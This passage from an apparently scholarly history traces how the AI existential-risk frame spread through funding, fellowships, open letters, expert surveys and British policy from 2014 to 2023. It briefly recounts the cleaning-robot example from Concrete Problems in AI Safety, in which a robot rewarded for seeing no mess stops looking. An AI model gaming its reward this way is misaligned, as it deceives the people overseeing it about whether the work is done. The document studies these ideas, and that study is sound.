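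Surveys of AI experts did not settle when superintelligence would arrive or whether it was a threat. Pueyo cites a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. Two-thirds of those said it was more than 25 years away and a quarter said it would never come. Etzioni concluded that experts did not regard it as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that a person could expect superintelligence in more than 25 years and still be worried about it. Their logic was sound, because Etzioni had asked about timing and not about danger.

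### From existential risk to accidents

Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. They included Dario Amodei, who would later lead Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who had already published with Yudkowsky. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from "poor design" (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini, *What Is AI Safety?*, 2025).

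The main example in *Concrete Problems* was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, or, if its reward depended on seeing no mess, it might stop looking. It might be too complicated for people to check often enough, try a dangerous experiment such as putting a wet mop in a socket, or carry habits learned in an office into a factory where they did harm. Each case corresponded to a problem that researchers could test with existing software. The paper mentions superintelligent agents with the wrong goals only to say that there is no need to invoke such extreme scenarios, and that doing so can lead to imprecise speculation.

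OpenAI had made a similar adjustment in its December 2015 announcement. Altman had referred to the end of humanity in his February blog post, whereas the announcement warned that AI could greatly damage society "if built or used incorrectly". The four texts, written within two years of each other, compare as follows.

| Text | Danger | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Existential catastrophe, as the likely default | A superintelligent machine with the wrong goals | Solve the problem of control before the machine exists |
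| Open letter, January 2015 | "Potential pitfalls" | Not specified | More research on robust and beneficial AI |
| OpenAI's announcement, December 2015 | Great damage to society | AI that people build or use incorrectly | A leading laboratory that puts the public good first |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Accidents | Poor design | Experiments on five research problems |

The later texts dropped extinction first, along with the intelligence explosion, the single machine that outruns all rivals, and the claim that disaster was the default. They also weakened the demand that safety come before capability, recommending work on both at once. They kept the idea that what people ask for can differ from what they want, which Wiener had published in *Science* in 1960.

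Some of the researchers behind *Concrete Problems* had not changed their minds about the danger, but they had found a vocabulary for working on it with colleagues who disagreed. The vocabulary spread quickly, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that several communities can use together without agreeing on its meaning. The claim that AI might end the human race still had a large informal literature, but it dropped so far out of technical writing that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which set out to discuss it, could name no earlier technical agenda that did so explicitly at length. A newcomer to AI safety after 2016 could therefore spend years on cleaning robots and faulty rewards without having to decide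 whether the claim was true, alongside colleagues who had taken the job because of it.

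## Building an expert network without a mass membership, 2014 to 2022

Between 2014 and 2022 the existential-risk frame spread mainly through grants and hiring. A few rich donors funded student groups, fellowships and research centres, whose members went on to jobs in AI companies, think tanks and government offices. Hardly anyone voted, marched or paid dues because of the frame.

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. At first they favoured causes such as mosquito nets for malarial parts of Africa. AI became a higher priority as more of them accepted Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first.

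Open Philanthropy began to prioritise risks from AI in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, wrote then that people had little status or money to gain by working on these risks, according to a 2023 feature in the Anchorage Daily News. The organisation therefore set out to build a supply of young people who would join the leading AI companies and push for change from inside. By mid-2023 it had put nearly half a billion dollars into the effort.

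### From a reading group to a Senate office

Grants funded every later step. The largest known grants appear in Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The Stanford figure comes from the Anchorage feature.

| Recipient | Amount | Date or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017, for work on AI safety |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million, then $42 million | Before its launch in 2019, and in 2021 |
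| Stanford Existential Risk Initiative | More than $1.5 million | Student research and a yearly conference |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million | 2022, for its first group of fellows |
| Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |

Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 had been $10 million. CSET alone received nearly ten times as much.

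Stanford students were often more interested in the existential risk from AI than their teachers were. In 2018 Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, helped to design a first-year class on preventing human extinction. He expected students to worry about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but some cared more about a machine that might become as clever as people and destroy them. In 2022 Gabriel Mukobi, a student who had come to the subject through the campus effective altruism club, started a group called Stanford AI Alignment. He drew his recruitment plan as a tree, with a broad group of students as the soil and the most promising ones rising through the trunk. He also planned to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". His invitation to other students offered free bubble tea and warned of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment".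 It did not mention effective altruism, the movement that had brought the idea to Stanford.

Within about a year, similar clubs had appeared on some 20 campuses in the United States and Europe. They taught machine learning and helped members find jobs. Open Philanthropy's university fellowship paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance. Their groups could claim expenses of up to $100,000 a year.

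The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours reached students who had no club. It ranked the world's problems and suggested jobs that might help solve them. In 2022 it released its longest problem profile, on existential risk from AI. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton says he wrote the profile for people who had spent some time on the website but otherwise knew little about effective altruism.

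Even critics of the network acknowledged that Congress and the federal agencies had too few staff who understood technology, and fellowships filled that gap. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work in government. Horizon, which Politico says Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022, used this arrangement to place fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. By autumn 2023, more than a dozen AI fellows held such posts. The three senators who led on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

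Jason Matheny's career shows how high people in the network could rise without having to persuade the general public. He was the founding director of CSET, then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, then became head of RAND, the think tank best known for its work on nuclear strategy. In 2023 he also joined the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's directors.

### Anthropic and FTX

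Anthropic came out of the same network. Dario Amodei, who had helped write *Concrete Problems*, left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded a rival laboratory that promised to put safety first. Jaan Tallinn, who had backed DeepMind, led Anthropic's first investment round, of $124 million. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested.

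The personal ties were just as close. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and once shared a house with Dario. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Singularity Institute, went to work for Open Philanthropy and by 2023 was one of Anthropic's four board members. An Open Philanthropy spokesman said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested in Anthropic for the same reasons he gave to charity, and that any profit would go to philanthropy.

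Anthropic's founders were repeating the reasoning behind OpenAI, except that one of the laboratories they hoped to improve on was now OpenAI itself.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's next funding round, of $580 million, in 2022. That year he also started a charity, the FTX Future Fund, which by the end of June had committed about $132 million to AI safety and other causes. The Fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that could substantially change its staff's forecasts about AI. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the Fund closed. Relying on large donors had let the network raise far more in four months than small subscriptions could have, but it also meant that the network could lose that money within a week. The network survived because Open Philanthropy continued to fund it.

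### How the community formed its beliefs

Bankman-Fried's money also prompted the best-known academic study of the network. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed the study's lead researcher, Shazeda Ahmed, who had noticed the tight-knit group at AI events as a graduate student at Berkeley. In 2022 she wanted to know how a sudden influx of money would change it. Some of the Future Fund's grants paid for computer science professors to take a semester off from teaching to do research. Ahmed says the professors saw these as ordinary grants and did not look into the ideas behind the money.

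Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They worked as ethnographers do, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), by observing how people behaved on forums, forecasting platforms and in prize competitions. An abstract that Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, published for an earlier talk names four sites where the community produced and passed on its beliefs:

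- Web forums and career advice, where newcomers met members and learned which jobs mattered.
- Forecasting, in which people estimated when human-level AI would arrive. Many also kept a figure for "P(doom)", their own probability that advanced AI would end badly.
- Research papers on AI safety, which members often discussed on the same forums.
- Prize competitions. One contest in 2022 offered $20,000 for short arguments that would convince policy-makers, executives and AI researchers to take the risk seriously.

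Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these activities reinforced one another. For instance, a forecast that human-level AI might arrive within 20 years gives a student a reason to change careers, and the student may later write papers that forecasters use. Because members were spread across companies, universities and policy organisations, their beliefs were certain to be heard in debates about AI.

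The study describes well how the community worked, but it is weak evidence that the community was unusually closed. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine other groups in depth, so they could not say whether researchers on algorithmic bias, for example, were more open. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the study as an example of defining AI safety by its interest in catastrophe. A researcher who uses that definition will find shared beliefs about catastrophe partly because she has left out everyone else. Ahmed's paper also appeared in a special issue whose contributors had reviewed each other's work, one of its editors told Hendrix.

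The community did much the same with its own research. In 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* noted that AI safety still had no independent conference, although large AI conferences held workshops on it. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong and a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, writers have to win the trust of existing members to join the Forum, and working on AI safety for a living is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy.

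Edwards saw that forum comments worked somewhat like peer review, since writers changed their texts in response. But the commenters were rarely outside experts, and he described the result as "a kind of alternate universe". *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes a community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary and overlapping sources of funding. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that a close group that relies on trust and reputation can become a monoculture and stop noticing its shared mistakes.

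Researchers in the field reply that ordinary publication is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers now hand the job to ChatGPT. These are fair reasons for publishing early, but they don't explain why so few people outside the circle checked the work afterwards. Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, concludes that the ideas were not getting enough scrutiny.

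### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Private agreement counts for little in politics unless officials regard the people who agree as experts. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argued that AI researchers met that condition. Belfield worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so he was describing a community to which he belonged. He applied five conditions that the political scientist Mai'a Cross had set out for an epistemic community to be persuasive:

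1. The issue is uncertain and prominent.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
3. The field has respected data, and its aims fit existing institutions.
4. The experts act at an early or technical stage of policy.
5. They are more credible and united than their rivals.

Belfield thought that AI researchers broadly met all five. More than 8,000 people had signed the open letter that followed the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. In January 2017 another conference, at Asilomar in California, produced 23 principles that several thousand researchers signed. One principle called for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", words that the 2015 letter had avoided. The European Commission had appointed a group of 52 experts and seemed likely to base its regulation on their advice.

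Researchers also had bargaining power, because companies could not easily replace them. In 2018, after 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project called Maven, the company announced it would not renew its contract.

Belfield's precedent was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's nuclear missiles. American scientists and strategists, some of them at RAND, had reasoned that a country able to shoot down missiles might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would respond by building more missiles. They took this argument into government and discussed it with Soviet scientists, whose country's leaders had at first seen nothing wrong with defending their own cities. Emanuel Adler traced this process in a 1992 article in the same journal issue as Haas's essay.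 As with AI, a small group explained a danger that few politicians could have worked out alone, and did not need a mass membership to do it.

The comparison is weaker on evidence. Nuclear missiles existed, and engineers could test an interceptor or compare its cost with that of another warhead. Nobody had a comparable way to measure the risk of losing control of a machine that had not been built. Belfield could point to respected data on biased software and on how often AI systems made mistakes, but these data don't measure the risk of extinction.

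The AI community was not united on the same question either. Belfield's definition covered almost everyone who worked on AI or campaigned about it. His list of new organisations included both OpenAI and the Algorithmic Justice League, which fights discrimination by software. Many of the 8,000 signatures came from people who had never endorsed the existential-risk frame. He acknowledged that other scholars doubted whether even the narrower group concerned with military AI was coherent enough to match the arms controllers.

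The two groups of experts also had different relationships with those building the technology. Governments owned the missiles, so the strategists were advising the people who could stop building them. In AI, companies did most of the building and employed many of the experts. Belfield rightly emphasised that these experts had power because they could threaten to leave. But when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they started another company building advanced AI.

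Belfield expected the opportunity to narrow as AI became less of a novelty and political positions hardened, though he doubted that it would close.

### What officials thought before 2023

Access to officials did not mean they were convinced. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020, all of whom dealt with AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for companies or campaign groups. The interviews covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years and how well governments were handling them.

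The interviewees were mainly sceptical about governments. Several thought that serious measures would come only after a disaster. When asked what would happen in a sudden international crisis involving AI, one interviewee who had written AI policy said, "I'm not sure". Another compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next task.

They were also wary of the vocabulary. One believed that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders, who would find it "too far out", and suggested "tail end risk mitigation", which was closer to ideas they already used. Another hoped that within three to five years he could tell a four-star general that he worked on existential risk "and not be looked at like I'm a doomsday prepper". Several remarked on the influence of articles about AI by famous figures such as Henry Kissinger.

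A network without voters behind it could still win small changes if someone in it knew the right person and nobody important objected. One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that the risks deserved more attention, and helped change a few words in a directive so that a significant sum would go to research on ethics. He said the member neither understood the subject nor cared about it.

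On the four-stage scale, these officials had reached awareness, and a few were working towards a later stage. But the sample was only 16 people, whom Nathan and Hyams found through trusted contacts and those people's own contacts, so it cannot show what officials in general believed. It probably leaned towards people who already took such risks seriously, which makes their reluctance to use the words in front of their superiors more significant.

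### Did the fellowships buy influence?

When lawmakers took up AI in 2023, critics asked whether the network had bought access to them. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest or draft laws that might benefit those funders. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a nominally independent foundation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Some critics also said the resulting rules would suit the leading AI companies.

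Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even when Horizon's founders were its consultants. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Both pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. Zwetsloot said he would prefer government offices to have their own permanent experts, partly so that company lobbyists could not overpower them.

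These replies are a stronger answer to the charge that fellows faced a loyalty test than to the charge of influence. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. People who already cared about such risks were presumably more likely to apply, even without any screening for their views. The scale of the funding is hard to establish. Open Philanthropy would not tell Politico what it had spent on fellows after the first $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's budget still came from it. On Hendrix's podcast, Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, put spending on congressional fellowships at $10 million a year but gave no source.

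Placement data can show which offices had a fellow, who paid the salary and where the fellow had worked before. That is enough to establish access and a possible conflict of interest, but not what the fellow changed, because a senator who already worried about AI was more likely to want a fellow who knew about it. Job titles also don't show what fellows worked on. The biosecurity fellow in Senator Todd Young's office had little to do with AI policy, according to the senator's spokesperson, and an AI fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a law that subsidised computer chips.

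Schumer and the three senators with Horizon fellows published a joint plan for AI policy in May 2024. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, notes that the plan drew headlines for its focus on innovation, though it included a section on safeguarding against AI risks. If the fellows had captured these offices, one would expect a plan more focused on risk. They may still have helped get that section included, but outsiders can't tell from a staff list.

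Drafts are better evidence. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed several people a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND later said this was because the proposal was not yet final, and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. That September, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley announced a plan that included licensing. A researcher with both texts could look for shared clauses and unusual phrases, and check whether they appeared in anyone else's earlier proposals.

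## The open letters of 2023 and the British government's response

Before 2023, even sympathetic officials avoided the words "existential risk" in front of their superiors. By November 2023, the British prime minister had used them in public, and 28 governments had signed a declaration about the dangers of advanced AI.

Before the open letters appeared, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free, on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Neither came close to threatening humanity. The existential-risk frame had always had little to do with everyday experience, but now millions of people could talk to a machine whose makers could not fully explain its answers. Microsoft and Google were also visibly racing to put such software into their products.

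### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to make them stop if they refused. The letter is dated 22 March, but most people first saw it a week later. Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March, with more than 1,100 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the methods behind modern AI. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, gives 29 March as the day he signed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), someone had shared the text on social media too early, and pranksters had added false names to the list.

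The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups. The letter blamed an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". Yudkowsky, by contrast, blamed technical error. The letter's criticism of the laboratories and their leaders gave the industry a reason to resent it.

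The staff presented the danger as four questions, asking whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, let them automate all the jobs, let nonhuman minds replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two belong to the existential-risk frame, while the first two are examples of frame extension. The staff also extended the frame in the references, where they listed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* beside a well-known paper on the harms of existing language models.

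The institute also offered precedents. Its newsletter that week, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), recalled the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb urged restraint over using it against Japan. The FAQs cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering after halting some of their own experiments. The biologists could stop because they controlled the experiments, whereas the atomic scientists had to persuade others and failed. Most signatories of the pause letter were also asking others to stop, and no leading laboratory paused.

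### Airstrikes, a resignation and a hearing

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an article in *Time* on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt. He wanted governments to be ready to bomb data centres that broke the limits, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. On 30 March, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed.

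On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had once thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He was hard to dismiss as a salesman or a crank because he had given up his job to criticise his own life's work. Almost nobody had heard about I. J. Good's change of mind in 1998, but by 2023 reporters were assigned to the subject and organisations were eager to repeat what Hinton said.

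On 16 May Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 remark about the threat to humanity's existence, then recast it as a warning about employment by suggesting that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs. After another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that this was not Altman's worst fear, Altman said that the technology could do significant harm to the world and that if it went wrong it could "go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, but he proposed a government agency to license the most capable systems.

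### The extinction statement

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Open Philanthropy had supported, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Hinton, Bengio, Russell and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign.

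Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained in Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* why the organisers chose "extinction" over "existential risk". He said that "existential risk" means different things to different people, and the organisers did not want anyone to think they meant a damaged economy. "Extinction" is clear, but it leaves out permanent disempowerment, which Bostrom's definition of existential risk had included.

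The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war made this extreme claim easier to accept. By 2023 nearly every reader had lived through a pandemic, and Russia, a nuclear power, was at war in Ukraine. Governments already had treaties, agencies and budgets for both dangers, so the comparison suggested a similar response to AI. Hendrycks made this explicit in the press release, calling for the same level of effort that countries had put into avoiding nuclear war.

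But the comparison is loose. Most pandemics and many nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild, so these are catastrophic risks that might become existential in the worst case. The sentence also ranks AI with them only as a priority, without estimating how likely any of the three is. The press release's headline went further, describing the risk of extinction from AI as "on scale with nuclear war".

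The sentence also does not specify a cause. Extinction "from AI" could come from an AI system with the wrong goals, a terrorist using AI, or a war between countries racing to build it. In Benford and Snow's terms, the sentence identifies a problem but contains no attribution of blame, and it has no prognostic framing because it does not specify who should mitigate the risk or how.

Rivals could sign the statement together because it proposed no remedy. Altman could believe that building AI carefully would mitigate the risk, while Bengio, who had asked for a pause in March, could believe that stopping would. A Chinese professor could sign because the text blames no country. The 2015 letter from Puerto Rico had won broad support by being vague about the danger and clear about the remedy, which was more research. By 2023 the organisers could be blunt about the danger, as long as they left the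 remedy out.

### How one signature led to the next

In the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that it can be "difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" and that they meant the short text to overcome this. They collected the names privately and published them all at once, more than 300 on the first day according to Fortune (2023), so nobody had to go first. In Granovetter's threshold model, this is like asking everyone in the crowd in advance and announcing the answers together.

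The earlier warnings probably helped too. A professor who agreed with Yudkowsky in March risked being laughed at, but by June they could point to Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at Data and Society and a critic of the frame, told Heaven that the chorus had become "too loud to be ignored". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, still gave the signatories' names as a reason to take the danger seriously, adding that many of the signatories were independent of industry.

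The wave of signatures is much weaker evidence that people had changed their minds. Hinton had changed his, by his own account, but the three chief executives had been familiar with the argument for years. Signing was also easy for a company, because the sentence did not require it to do anything. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline the same day whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

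### What the pause-letter signatories wanted

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the March letter to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had signed with any real hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic vision in parts of the letter.

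Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, also signed. He thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but saw that its famous signatories would help it influence the public. Another signatory had not read all of it. These signatories all believed that companies were moving too fast. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, wanted regulators to act and thought that a thousand signatures alone would change nothing.

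Their fears covered misinformation, fraud, weapons, job losses, low pay for data workers and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software engineer, was one of the few who worried most about extinction. He argued that nobody should build a technology with even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, the method of training machines by reward, quoted Norbert Wiener's 1960 argument about machines that do what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Barto also signed the extinction statement in May.

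The sample was small, the paper was coursework without peer review, and people with reservations may have been more likely to answer a student's email. Even so, the paper is enough to show that the pause letter's signatures can't be read as a count of people who believed in the existential-risk frame. The number of signatures is also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec put it at over 50,000 within two months, but the institute's page later showed 31,810. The May statement is different because it was a single sentence, so people couldn't sign it while rejecting most of what it said. Its signatories accepted that extinction was a serious enough possibility to deserve priority, though they may have disagreed about everything else.

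### Why two surveys of researchers disagree

People choose whether to sign an open letter, so surveys are a better guide to what AI researchers in general think. AI Impacts, a project that began at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran the best-known series in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. These surveys have also helped to spread the existential-risk frame. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the 2016 survey was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017.

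*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the survey's third wave, which covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or journals. In one version of a question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

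AI Impacts collected the fourth wave of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those invited by mistake. The median doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%.

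The answers changed less than the doubling suggests. People asked for such probabilities tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passes half. That share was 51% in the new wave, across three versions of the question. In 2023 it was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording.

A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how Karanam and her colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Existential risk ranked sixteenth among the concerns, below hype.

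| Question | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment (AI Impacts, 2023) | 1,321 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same question (AI Impacts, December 2024) | Part of a sample of 1,580 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| "What worries you most about AI?" (UCL) | 3,718 | Malicious use 10.6%, misuse 9.9%, misinformation 8.8%, jobs 7.1%, hype 5.1%, existential risk 3.4% |

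These results are compatible. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity at some point and a 90% chance that fake videos will disrupt the next election. She would answer "5%" if asked for the probability of extinction, but "fake videos" if asked what worries her most. In terms of resonance, the closed question measures whether a claim is credible to her, because it raises the possibility and requires a number. The open question measures whether the claim is salient, because it shows what she thinks of unprompted.

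The AI Impacts survey supports this explanation. Respondents also rated their concern about a list of scenarios for the next 30 years. In the 2024 wave, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, compared with 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. The order is much the same as at UCL, even though half the AI Impacts respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a one in ten chance.

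Lists also have a drawback, because people tend to find something alarming in most of the items. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them each more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Losses that large could occur without any deaths, so these ratings are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

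The UCL figure depends on how the answers were coded. Karanam's team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Combining the three would give up to 8.4%, close to the figure for misinformation, although some of the answers about control concerned ordinary software. The question could only establish that few researchers put the existential threat first, although her title suggests that researchers are not concerned about it.

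The gap is still a reason to doubt that the closed-question numbers reflect firm beliefs. By Bostrom's reasoning, a 10% chance of extinction should outweigh almost any other worry. Most researchers either don't reason that way or don't have much confidence in the number. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so some were probably estimating the risk while barely knowing the argument for it.

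Survey results also depend on who is asked. Before anyone had spoken at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. The AI Impacts sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

Concern about the danger did not lead researchers to agree on a remedy either. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and 34% if it developed more slowly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have changed in two years, but we can't tell by how much from two different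 surveys that asked different questions.

### Britain in eight months

No government took up the frame faster than Britain's. On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter became news, the government published a white paper on AI that briefly described existential risk as high-impact but low-probability. By 2 November, it had a standing body to examine the most capable systems. The table shows which stage of adoption each step represents.

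| Date in 2023 | Step | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | The white paper mentions existential risk | Awareness |
| 24 April | The government announces £100 million for a taskforce, mainly to build up British AI | Institution, but for another purpose |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Endorsement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety | Endorsement |
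| 18 June | The government names Ian Hogarth as chair of the taskforce | Institution |
| September | Officials limit the summit to "frontier AI", the most capable general models | Institution |
| 1 November | 28 countries and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration | Endorsement, of catastrophic risk |
| 2 November | Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute | Institution |

Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April warning that a race to build "God-like AI" could lead to "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". The essay reached people who did not read LessWrong. He was well placed to act as a broker because he knew the laboratories, shared the safety researchers' worries and wrote for a newspaper that ministers read.

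The statement issued after Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". When the extinction statement came out six days later, he repeated its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and assured the public that the government was looking at it "very carefully". That October he quoted the sentence in a speech, but told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk. The repeated wording is good evidence that the existential-risk frame was spreading.

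The British government could move quickly because it already had the money. Ministers had promised the £100 million to help Britain build and use its own AI models, but under Hogarth the taskforce turned to testing models built by others. Hogarth called the £100 million the largest sum any state had committed to AI safety. He told the *Financial Times* that he worried a great deal about AI-designed viruses and cyber-attacks. These are mainly dangers of misuse, and a security official could recognise them without believing that AI would go rogue.

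Sunak also wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, which would have given the country a leading role outside the European Union. Acharya's account of localization would predict that an idea with that kind of local benefit succeeds.

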